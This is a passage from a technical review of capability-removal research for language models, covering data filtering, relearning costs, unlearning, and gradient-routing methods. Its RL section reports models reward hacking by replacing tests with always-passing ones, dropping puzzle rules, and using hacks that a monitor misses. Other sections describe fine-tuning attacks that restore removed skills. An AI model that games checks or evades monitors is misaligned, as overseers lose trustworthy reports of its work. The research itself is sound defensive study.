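Under target thinning, replies to check still appear in the model's context, and it might learn from them. Marosi and Antal therefore also trained models only on games in which no check ever occurs, then tested them on the first check in unseen games. These models gave the top rank among legal replies to the move actually played in 65% to 68% of games, compared with 68% to 71% for fully supervised models. Picking a legal reply at random would match the move played in 29% of games, and picking the most common move would match it in about 40%.

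This result overstates the models' ability, because the test considers only legal replies. The models had learned which moves are good, but had only partly learned that a check must be answered. They put 45% to 52% of their total probability on legal replies, compared with 85% to 91% for fully supervised models.

The models trained without checks had also partly learned to use the position to tell which moves were legal. One test compared the same two quiet moves in two positions, with a different move legal in each, so a model that ignored the position could not get both right. The models trained without checks preferred the legal move in both positions in 65% of pairs at 9.7 million parameters and 78% at 163 million, compared with 93% to 97% for fully supervised models.

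Restoring the targets mainly taught the missing rule, that a player in check must get out of it. A model with 64 million parameters that had never been trained on these targets put about half its probability on moves that would have been legal without the check. After a million tokens with the targets back in the loss, a third of its total probability had shifted away from those moves, mostly to king moves. Its ranking of the legal replies did not change.

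A few examples could teach the model one kind of reply to check without teaching it another. Marosi and Antal took one of the models that had seen no checks and trained it on 3,072 replies to checks by a knight, which a player cannot block. The probability it gave to legal replies to knight checks rose from 57% to 90%. In positions where blocking was the only legal reply, the probability it gave to legal replies fell from 39% to 35%, as it did after the same amount of training on ordinary moves. Training on examples of blocking raised it to 89%.

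### The cost of bringing the skill back

To measure how quickly models could learn a withheld skill, Marosi and Antal took chess models that had never been supervised on the withheld targets, restored all the targets, and trained until the models gave legal replies 60% of the probability. Starting from the latest checkpoint of each training run, this took only a small fraction of the tokens that a new network of the same size needed, with upper bounds from 0.10% to 0.78% depending on the run.

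These figures leave out 50 preparatory steps that did not use the withheld targets. The saved checkpoints lacked the running averages that the training algorithm uses to set its step sizes, so 20 steps re-estimated them and another 30 gradually raised the learning rate. Including these steps raises the range to 3.1–7.5%. The lower range better measures how much withheld data is needed, while the higher range is closer to the total training required.

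A second test used an artificial rule, because a well-trained network might learn any new rule quickly. This permuted rule consistently replaces each correct reply to check with a different move, so a certain king move might always become a certain rook move. New networks learned the real and permuted rules in nearly the same number of tokens, but never-supervised models needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens for the permuted rule as for the real one. Much of the saving is therefore specific to real chess.

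Some of this head start comes from general chess skill, however. In one set of tests on advanced checkpoints, learning the real rule took 0.23% to 0.78% of the training a new network needed. The permuted rule took 12 to 17 times as much as the real one, or about 3% to 13% of the training for a new network. To follow the permuted rule, a model still has to work out a good reply before translating it, so ordinary chess skill helps with that rule too.

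### A wider gap that is cheaper to close

As never-supervised models progress, they fall further behind fully supervised ones, yet they need less data to acquire the skill. Two differences explain this:

deficit = log odds of the supervised model − log odds of the never-supervised model

surplus = log odds of the supervised model − log odds of the level to be reached

Models are always compared with a supervised model at the same background loss. As background loss fell from 2.8 to 1.85, the supervised chess model's odds of a legal reply grew fivefold and the never-supervised model's grew 1.5-fold, so the never-supervised model's deficit widened. Because the target level is fixed, the surplus grew too.

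Once the surplus is positive, each additional unit cuts the relearning cost about tenfold in chess and web text and fourfold in SMILES. A single line through all three gives

relearning cost ≈ 10^(−0.53 − 0.97 × surplus)

This is 30% of a new network's tokens at a surplus of 0, about 3% at 1 and 0.3% at 2. In a chess model with 64 million parameters, the measured share fell from 10.9% at a background loss of 2.21 to 0.9% at 1.88 and 0.25% at 1.62. If the targets return while the surplus is still negative, the model must first make the general progress it lacks.

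The model's own score is a poor predictor of this. Among 207 runs that started near the lowest possible score, the surplus ranked 85% of pairs correctly, while the score ranked only 53% correctly, barely better than chance. A developer may get a better estimate by training small supervised models for comparison, since Marosi and Antal found that small models predicted the delay in larger ones.

### Capitals and Rust at 7 billion parameters

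In two training runs, Marosi and Antal withheld the targets that state a country's capital, returned them at six checkpoints, and trained until the models gave the right capital a probability of 20%. From the last checkpoint, this took 1.8% of the tokens a new network needed in one run and 1.1% in the other. From the two checkpoints before that, it took between 11% and 22%. From the three earliest, neither run reached 20% within 592 million tokens. As in chess, an arbitrary assignment of capitals to countries was much harder to learn from the last checkpoint, where it took 12 times as many tokens as the true one. In a new network, it took only 1.3 times as many.

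They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on text from which a filter had removed 97% of the material on Rust, a programming language. It predicted Rust terms with 52% accuracy, compared with 76% for an unfiltered model. They then continued training on ordinary, unfiltered text:

| Share of the accuracy gap closed | Tokens after the return | Tokens a new network needed for the same accuracy | Cost |
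|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 9.4 million | 450 million | 2.1% |
| Three quarters | 40 million | 1.2 billion | 3.4% |
| Nine tenths | 341 million | 2.6 billion | 13% |

These percentages understate how much Rust the model needed, because they leave out about 259,000 tokens of Rust that the filter had let through. Including those, the model had read 28% as much Rust as the unfiltered model when half the gap had closed.

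The ability to write working code also returned much more slowly than the vocabulary. At the start, 18% of the filtered model's sample programs compiled, compared with 45% of the unfiltered model's. After 126 million tokens, the filtered model had closed more than three quarters of the vocabulary gap, but still only 20% of its programs compiled. After 500 million tokens, 37% did, close to the unfiltered model's 41%. This was a single run, but it suggests that a vocabulary test can greatly understate how much training is needed to restore a practical skill.

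Smaller models trained without any documents on astronomy, Rust or Chinese gave similar results. Eleven of the 12 closed half the gap with an unfiltered model using 1.9% to 7.5% of the relevant tokens a new network needed. This share did not fall as the models got larger. One likely reason is that they had to catch up with an unfiltered model that also improves with size, whereas the chess models only had to reach a fixed level.

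### Comparison with the filtering studies

These results seem to conflict with those of O'Brien and colleagues, whose filtered models were still behind after 305 million tokens of fine-tuning. Marosi and Antal point out that this was only 0.055% of those models' pretraining, while the Rust model's additional training was up to 13% of its pretraining. The difference matters because a model trained for longer has a wider gap to close.

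This explanation is incomplete because the Rust model received far less text on the relevant subject. Rust made up 0.22% of the web text, so 500 million tokens contained only about 1.1 million tokens of Rust, whereas O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned on scientific papers about the filtered subject. Their small step size may have slowed learning, and the leftover Rust gave the Rust model a head start. The tests also differed, since a model can use its knowledge of other programming languages to predict Rust terms, but general knowledge is less help with specific facts about pathogens.

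Rathi and Radford found the same two trends in medicine. As models grew, the deficit widened and the repair took a smaller share of pretraining. According to Marosi and Antal, a fine-tuning attack in that study restored the unfiltered level with less than 0.2% of the pretraining tokens. That figure is a share of all pretraining, and the attack used only medical text. It is not comparable with the 2.1% for Rust, which is a share of what a new network needs to reach a given level of accuracy on ordinary web text.

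### Skills never learned and skills lost

Marosi and Antal also compared models never supervised on answering checks with models that had learned the skill and then lost it. They removed the skill by withdrawing the targets partway through training, by gradient ascent, or by RMU. When both kinds of model started with the same probability on legal replies, the never-supervised ones needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens to reach 60%.

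The contrast was sharper when only 10% of the targets returned. Never-supervised models reached the level in 5 of 13 cases, and the others in 51 of 52. Half of those 52 were already at that level after a short warm-up, before any targets returned. Models unlearned by gradient ascent recovered a competence of 0.81 to 0.91 within 12 training steps, even though the loss still excluded replies to check, while never-supervised models hardly changed. As in Deeb and Roger's experiments, unlearning had hidden much of the skill.

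On the SMILES task of closing a ring of atoms, never-supervised models needed 4 to 11 times as many tokens to learn the skill as models that had lost it needed to relearn it. The difference nearly disappeared for subject-verb agreement in web text, where the ratio ranged from 0.8 to 2.7. Withdrawal and gradient ascent had not fully removed agreement, leaving competence at 0.61 to 0.74, compared with about 0.50 for never-supervised models. A new network also needed only about 2% of its tokens to learn agreement, so earlier learning could not help much.

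Two small chess models that had kept 3% of the targets needed a quarter as much training, once the withheld targets were returned, as models that had kept none. A filter that misses a few percent of the relevant material may therefore lose much of its protection.

Marosi and Antal found eight directions in the network's activity that linked attacked squares to king moves. Blocking them removed 50% to 64% of the squares' influence on those moves, but it took only 2.9% more training to acquire the skill with these directions blocked than with eight random ones blocked. The models may have used what was left of the link or learned another. Like the pruned DistilBERT, they did not need the original mechanism intact as long as training rewarded the result.

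The weight change needed to restore the skill was also small and partly reusable. In small chess models, the researchers recorded how the returned targets had changed the weights at one checkpoint and added the same change to later checkpoints, with no further training. This raised the probability on legal replies from about 35% to just over 60%. The change had no effect in a network trained from a different random start. If language models behave the same way, someone who restored a capability in one version could reuse the weight change on later versions from the same training run.

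### Related material in the remaining data

Much of what substitutes for the missing targets, broadly called "general progress", comes from closely related material. Chess positions without a check can still teach king safety, because a player may not move the king onto an attacked square or move a piece that shields the king from attack. When Marosi and Antal also removed the targets for such positions, corpus support fell by 63%, whereas removing 29% of positions at random reduced it by 33%.

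Language models also learn grammatical patterns partly from sentences that don't contain them. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied 15 grammatical patterns in models with 67 million parameters. They used influence functions, which estimate how much each training sentence affects a given prediction, to find the 60,000 sentences that most supported a pattern without containing it. For example, "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves" supports the right choice between "themselves" and "itself" in more complicated sentences. Retraining without those sentences lowered accuracy on the pattern by a median of about 12 percentage points more than removing random sentences of similar length and vocabulary. It lowered accuracy on the other patterns by a median of only 0.3 points.

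Indirect evidence is enough for models to learn some grammatical patterns but not others. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) reports that models trained without a construction could usually still judge it fairly well. In *Under the Influence* (2026), Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues chose four patterns that they expected to depend on specific words or rare sentence types. Removing examples of these patterns from their two largest training sets, of 1.3 and 5.6 billion tokens, lowered accuracy to about chance or below for three of the four. The paper also cites a 2024 experiment by Oba and colleagues, in which models learned the grammar of invented words from direct examples but not from indirect ones.

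Sindlinger and colleagues removed training sentences that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland, along with many that mentioned only one. Accuracy fell by 3.7 percentage points in one corpus and 3.2 in Wikipedia, but the full models had learned only about a fifth of the facts to begin with. In the first corpus, the full model knew about 113 facts, and the filtered model failed on 52 of them, or nearly half. The net drop was smaller because the filtered model got about 30 other facts right that the full model had missed, partly because removing "Warsaw" also removed a likely wrong answer to questions about other capitals.

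### Facts inferred from scattered hints

A model may also work out a missing fact by combining documents that do not state it. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances between known cities and places with meaningless names, such as "City 50337". The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away, and the distances included some random error. The model had to combine several documents to identify City 50337 as Paris. It then answered questions about which country the city was in and what people ate there more accurately than chance, without seeing the distances again or reasoning in writing.

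Other models learned how biased a coin was from individual flips, or worked out a mathematical function from pairs of inputs and outputs. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both attempted. GPT-3.5 did worse with up to 200 of the examples in its prompt than it did after fine-tuning, so the fine-tuned model probably inferred the answer during training rather than while answering.

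Later work found related abilities. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes models that could report a habit, such as taking risks, after training only on choices that displayed it. In *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), GPT-4o learned descriptions of fictitious chatbots and could then recognize one from examples of its replies. The smaller GPT-4o mini showed no sign of this.

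The task in these experiments was easier than recovering a filtered fact would be. Treutlein and colleagues supplied about 5,000 examples for each place, all using the same name for it. GPT-3.5 also already knew a lot about Paris and only had to connect the new name to it. If a laboratory method were missing from all the training data, a model would have no existing knowledge of the method to draw on. However, Treutlein and colleagues found the ability unreliable in models that are now far behind the best, so those failures are weak evidence about what current models can infer.

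### Response to removal or general learning

A model that never receives training targets for a skill gets no error signal on it, so nothing should trigger compensation in the strict sense. Whatever ability such models still pick up should therefore come from what they would have learned anyway.

The thinning formula provides a test of this because it assumes that the rest of the data contributes the same amount whatever share of the targets remains. If a network with no targets compensated by learning more from the rest of the data, the value of τ taken from that network would be too high for models that kept some targets, and the formula would predict smaller deficits than those models have.

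In chess, the measured deficits were slightly larger than predicted. With 5% of the targets, models with 9.7 million parameters shifted by an average of −1.28, against a predicted −1.22. In the 64-million-parameter models, the largest difference between the measured and predicted shifts was 0.13, at a measured shift of −1.88. Any compensation was therefore small, and the approximations in the formula could explain all of it.

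Compensation is more plausible in the closing-bracket task. The never-supervised model gave the right bracket a probability of 27% to 43%, and models that kept some targets did much worse than the formula predicted from this, by 1.36 in log odds. Perhaps the model with no targets developed another way to track brackets, which was less useful to models that had some. But the formula also predicted deficits that were too small for three skills that never-supervised models had not learned at all, and compensation can't explain those errors. The formula may fit these tasks badly. A more direct test would be to compare the internal mechanisms of the never-supervised and fully supervised bracket models and ablate any that only the first one uses.

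## Domains confined to modules that can be deleted

Marosi and Antal's results with chess models suggest that a filter can lose much of its protection by missing a few percent of the relevant text. Gradient routing is meant to tolerate such misses. It trains a capability into one part of the network, which the developer deletes before release. The dangerous text stays in the training data, but text labelled as dangerous can update only that part.

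Researchers who prune a finished network first have to find the neurons that hold a concept, and Lo and colleagues' ranking did that badly. With gradient routing, researchers choose the location in advance. However, the rest of the network might still learn the same material, because it also processes the dangerous text and is updated by any that is unlabelled. Deleting the chosen module would not remove that second copy.

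### Routing text to a designated part

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced the method. The network reads and predicts every text as usual, and only the learning step changes. In simplified form, each weight follows the rule

new weight = old weight − step size × mask × gradient of the loss

where the mask depends on both the weight and the text. A mask of 1 gives ordinary training, and a mask of 0 stops the weight from learning anything from that text.

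In one test, Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 28 million parameters on children's stories. The forget set, a fifth of the total, was every story that mentioned a forest, tree or woodland. They added spare neurons to some layers. For chosen words in the forget set, they slowed or reversed learning in the original neurons of those layers. After training, they deleted the spare neurons and briefly fine-tuned the model on other stories to repair the damage.

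When every forget story had a label, the filtered model best resisted retraining on 64 forget stories. Gradient routing did no better than RMU after adjustment for the general damage that routing caused. When some labels were missing, gradient routing beat filtering both before and after retraining. But routing also made the model worse at the other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of text routed.

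### Absorption

The advantage with missing labels is surprising, because an unlabelled forget story updates the whole network. Cloud and colleagues attribute it to an effect they call absorption. Training on labelled text first builds useful features in the designated part. These features also help predict similar unlabelled text, which leaves less error for the rest of the network to correct.

This could work because the gradient of the loss shrinks as the model's prediction improves. If the model gives the right token a probability of p, the gradient with respect to that token's logit is p − 1. If the rest of the network alone would give the right token a probability of 0.2, the gradient has a size of 0.8. If the designated part has already raised the probability to 0.9, the size is 0.1, an eighth of that. The smaller gradient still reaches the other weights, so absorption can slow the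 growth of a copy without ruling it out.

Two of the group's results fit this explanation. In a larger model, they routed the word "California" to one of the numbers that each layer passes to the next. After training, the same number was also linked to "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed. They also tested DEMix, an older design whose forget module switches off whenever the model reads text without a forget label. The rest of the network therefore had to learn the unlabelled forget stories, and deleting the module removed the knowledge only when every forget story had a label.

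A test on dangerous knowledge gave less clear results. Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 0.7 billion parameters and routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine". Deleting the designated neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on WMDP's biology papers and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the immediate damage was not selective. The group then repaired the model with 32 steps on web text and retrained it on two of the biology papers. Compared with before the deletion, its loss was still 0.18 higher on biology but only 0.03 higher on web text. The gap was almost as large when they left the 20 routed tokens out of the loss calculation, so the deletion had affected more than those words. The test had no filtered model for comparison, so it is hard to judge how much biology the model had lost.

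### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking. In each layer, they set aside one of 32 attention heads and 64 MLP neurons for the forget set. How the network trains then depends on the label:

| Text | Active while the model reads it | Updated afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled forget | Whole network | Designated part only |
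| Labelled retain | Everything except the designated part | Everything except the designated part |
| Unlabelled | Whole network | Whole network |

Training on the retain texts makes the network better able to function without the designated part, so deleting that part does less harm. These texts can be a small share of the data. In the group's main experiments, 75% to 90% of the harmless text had no label.

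The original method blocked the gradient at the neurons' outputs. This distorted what earlier layers learned and still let forget text update some weights outside the designated part. The new version calculates the gradient normally, then discards the updates to every weight outside that part.

Shilov and colleagues first tested the method on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget set. They left 1% of the Spanish text unlabelled. After the deletion, the masked model, which had 64 million parameters, was almost as bad at Spanish as a model that had never read any. Filtering that missed the same 1% left the model noticeably better at Spanish. However, the masked model was worse at English, about as good as the filtered model had been after 80% of its training.

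To measure how much unlabelled text the rest of the network had learned from, the group defined

leakage = forget tokens that give an ordinary model the same forget loss ÷ unlabelled forget tokens the masked model read

In one run, the masked model trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After the deletion, it predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. Leakage is the ratio of the second number to the first, here about 0.7%. For filtering, it is 100% by definition. The masked model's leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% at 64 million parameters, with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. Smaller models, down to 8 million parameters, leaked more.

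These figures may be too low. Deleting part of a network can make it assign Spanish words a lower probability than its remaining knowledge warrants. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this in their other experiments by adjusting the logits, but not when they measured leakage. The models were also all very small and spanned only an eightfold range in size, which is a weak basis for predicting what happens in large ones.

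Shilov and colleagues tested absorption more directly by measuring the updates that individual stories would cause with the masking switched off. Relative to the size of the weights, Spanish stories mostly updated the designated part and English stories mostly updated the rest. But the rest of the network received updates of roughly similar size from both languages, so the designated part evidently absorbs Spanish updates without fully protecting the other weights from them. They suggest that the direction of the updates matters as well as their size, which would explain why so little Spanish leaked.

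### Biology removed from a Wikipedia model

Real text is harder to label by topic than by which of two languages it is in, so Shilov and colleagues also trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia. They used Wikipedia's topic classifier to label biology articles, which made up 3.7% of the tokens, though many other articles also contain some biology. For comparison, they used a weak filter that removed only the biology articles and a strict one that also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

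The group expressed each loss as a compute penalty. A penalty of 5% means an ordinary model could reach the same loss with 5% less training than the unfiltered model received. On biology, the penalty was 99% for masking and 95% to 96% for the filters. The group then fine-tuned each model on text that was half biology until it predicted biology as well as the unfiltered model did.

| Method | Penalty on related subjects | Penalty on general subjects | Biology tokens needed to recover |
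|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | Not reported | Not reported | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 7% | −10% | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 67% | −15% | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 38% | 5% | 92 million |

The filtered models have negative penalties on general subjects because they spent the freed training time on other articles. Recovery after masking took the equivalent of two thirds of the about 137 million tokens in Wikipedia's biology articles, compared with a tenth after RMU. Anyone who can download Wikipedia has that much text, but the model would have to relearn much of the subject.

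A model that is worse at everything might also take longer to retrain. To check for this, the group fine-tuned earlier checkpoints of the filtered models, whose general loss matched the masked model's. The masked model recovered in about as many steps as the weakly filtered one and stayed ahead of the strictly filtered one for only about the first 100 steps. General weakness therefore doesn't explain the whole delay, but it may explain why masking had tied with the strict filter. The masked model's biology loss also fell faster at first than the weakly filtered model's, which suggests that the deletion had disrupted some of the knowledge rather than removing it.

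A developer might also want to keep the model from before the deletion for trusted users. With the settings used here, that model was poor at biology too, with a penalty of 85%, probably because so few weights could learn from the biology articles. Looser masking and a larger designated part reduced this penalty to 30%, but they also made the removal less thorough, with a penalty after deletion of 88% instead of 99%.

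### One module for each domain

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, designed a method for serving both kinds of user. Gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM) add several small MLPs, one per restricted domain, beside the large core MLP in each layer:

layer output = core(x) + m₁ × module₁(x) + m₂ × module₂(x) + …

Each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. With four modules, one training run gives 16 combinations of capabilities.

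When the model trains on virology text, the core and the virology module are both active. The module always learns from the text, and the core learns from it with a probability the developer chooses. On general text, the core always learns, and sometimes a random module is switched on and learns too, so that the core works well with or without modules.

Roland and colleagues report results as

compute ratio = training the baseline needs to reach the model's loss ÷ the baseline's full training

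The baseline is an ordinary model trained on all the data. A ratio of 0.6 means the model is as good as the baseline was 60% of the way through training. General knowledge of English already helps a model predict virology papers, so even a model that has never seen one scores well above zero. It is therefore more useful to compare the ratio with a filtered model's than with zero.

Varying how often the core may learn from restricted text gives the most direct evidence on whether it builds its own copy. The group did this with a small model and children's stories, treating four story topics as restricted domains:

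| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Topics removed, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM, core never learns from restricted text | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| GRAM, core learns from it 30% of the time | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| GRAM, core always learns from it | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Unlearning after training | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

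When the core always learned from restricted stories, its performance on the removed topics ended up halfway between that of a filtered model and the baseline, and brief fine-tuning almost closed the remaining gap to the baseline. The modules were active on all of those stories, so absorption by the modules was not enough to stop the core from learning the same knowledge. This is probably because the core learned from every story the modules did, so the modules never had a head start. Blocking some of the core's updates gives them that head start. With 30% blocked, GRAM removed the topics about as thoroughly as filtering did.

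Missing labels had much less effect when the modules had a head start. Roland and colleagues trained models with 400 million parameters on real text and hid half of the labels. Unlabelled text updated the core and every module. With all modules deleted, GRAM's compute ratio on the restricted domains was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering with the same missing labels. On general text, GRAM was slightly worse, at 0.96 against 0.99. The researchers attribute the advantage to absorption but have not examined the mechanism directly. They also had to make the modules much smaller to get good results.

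### Results up to 5 billion parameters

For their main test, Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens for each of four domains: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. GRAM roughly matched filtering on general text, on the domains it kept and on those it removed. It covered five combinations of domains with one training run, while filtering needed five. Fine-tuning mostly reversed the effects of an unlearning method applied after training, but GRAM withstood fine-tuning about as well as filtering did.

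A simpler method did about as well as GRAM when every label was correct. For this method, the group trained a core model on filtered data, froze it, and then trained a small set of LoRA weights for each domain. GRAM did better when labels were missing or several modules were on at once. A developer with reliable labels and only one restricted domain may not need gradient routing.

The group also trained models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, each keeping virology and removing the other three domains. GRAM's results stayed close to filtering's at every size. For both methods, the compute ratio on the removed domains fell as the models grew. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models mostly learn general language from specialist text, which a filtered model can learn from other text, while larger ones learn more that is specific to the domain. They trained only one model of each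 kind at 2 and 5 billion parameters. At 5 billion, GRAM was better than expected at virology, apparently because they had changed how they combined gradients without adjusting another setting.

Larger models also resisted fine-tuning better, but the attack was the same for every model, using 512 passages from each removed domain, or about 0.5 million tokens. That was 22% of the amount of text for each domain in the smallest model's training mixture (about 2.4 million tokens), but only 0.2% of the amount in the largest model's (about 250 million). Some of the improvement must come from this shrinking share.

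Roland and colleagues call this a limited adversary and expect partial recovery with more data or computing power. Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia model, which was much smaller than most of these, took 92 million tokens to recover fully. An attack with 0.5 million tokens can expose barely hidden knowledge, as it did in the unlearned model, but it can't show how much training a determined attacker would need.

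### Unwanted behaviour in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for whole answers or finished tasks. Models sometimes earn the reward in ways the developer did not intend, which is called reward hacking. A developer can use a monitor to detect and penalize hacks, but the model may then learn hacks that the monitor misses. Cloud and colleagues had already tried gradient routing on a related problem in a simple grid world, where an agent should reach one kind of square and avoid another. They trained a separate module for each kind of square, then used only the module for the kind the agent should reach. With 5% of squares labelled, this worked about as well as other methods did with six times as many labels.

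Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, applied the idea to language models. They froze a trained model and added two small sets of neurons, a retain adapter and a forget adapter. Answers flagged by a monitor update only the forget adapter, while all others update both. Flagging an answer doesn't change its reward, so evading the monitor earns the model no extra reward. After training, the developer deletes the forget adapter.

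In one experiment, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model solved arithmetic puzzles and returned each solution with code to test it. A monitor detected when the model cheated by replacing the test with one that always passes, but not when it removed the rule that each number may be used only once or substituted an easier puzzle. When detected hacks were penalized, the model stopped replacing the test but removed the rule in about 26% of its answers. With gradient routing, which used two adapters and deleted one after training, the model hacked in up to 38% of its answers before the deletion and 1.6% afterwards, compared with 4.7% at the start. When cheating was impossible, it also solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than at the start. When both adapters learned from every answer, the model still hacked about 22% of the time after the deletion.

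This result is weak evidence for absorption, because the model never took up the undetected hacks in training. Replacing the test already earned the full reward, so other hacks could not have increased it. Six simpler tasks with a 135-million-parameter model were more informative, because in some of them the model used undetected hacks throughout training. Deleting the forget adapter almost eliminated these too. In one task, deletion failed when Ward and colleagues swapped which hacks the monitor could detect, leaving a hack rate of about 60%. Unlike Shilov and colleagues, they also found no clear separation in the size of the updates to the two adapters.

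In a third experiment, a 32-billion-parameter model learned to do coding tasks by imitating recorded attempts, half of which contained hacks. Only a fifth of the hacks had labels. After the deletion, the model did not hack on any of 99 new tasks, even when the prompt told it to. A model trained without any of the hacks did so on about 30% of the tasks, as did the original model. The routed model was therefore less likely to hack than before training, but this does not prove that it had lost the ability. The group ran this training only once for each method.

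The main comparisons test the models without further training after the deletion, so it is unknown whether hacking would return if training continued. The hypothesis from the start of this report predicts that it would, because the flawed reward function would still reward hacks and, with the forget adapter gone, the model would have to learn them in the remaining weights. A developer who wanted to continue training would probably need to attach a new forget adapter first.

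### Costs and limits

Both methods need little extra computing. On general subjects, selective gradient masking wasted about 5% of the Wikipedia model's training, and GRAM used no more training compute than an ordinary model. Running GRAM with one module on adds at most 10% to the active parameters in the MLPs. But Roland and colleagues warn that building GRAM into a leading developer's training system would take considerable work. A developer hosting the model also has to store its modules, so anyone who steals the full set of weights gets the restricted capabilities too.

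Gradient routing tolerates missing labels better than filtering does, but someone still has to label enough of the dangerous material for a module to specialize in it. In most of these tests, labels were missing at random. A real classifier is more likely to miss a particular kind of document, such as an innocuous-looking chemistry paper, and a module that has never learned from similar text may not absorb it. The 60% failure in reinforcement learning shows that gradient routing can fail when the labelled examples don't represent the rest.

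Some knowledge may be impossible to separate into its own module. Cloud and colleagues trained a small network to compress and reconstruct images of the digits 0 to 4, and the code it learned also worked well for 5 to 9, which it had never seen. Similarly, a core that learns enough ordinary biology may be able to do much of what the deleted virology module did. Cloud and colleagues hope that gradient routing can reduce the harm that removing a capability does to related ones, but accept that some harm may be unavoidable. Shilov and colleagues expect that a user could supply the missing facts in a prompt, as with a model trained on filtered data.

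The largest model pretrained with gradient routing in these studies had 5 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models. The studies of both pretraining methods measured removal by how well a model predicts text, which may not reflect whether it can help someone carry out a dangerous task. Neither method was tested through the later stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant or agent. A developer who deletes a module and then trains the model on long technical tasks during those stages may again reward the capability that the module supplied.
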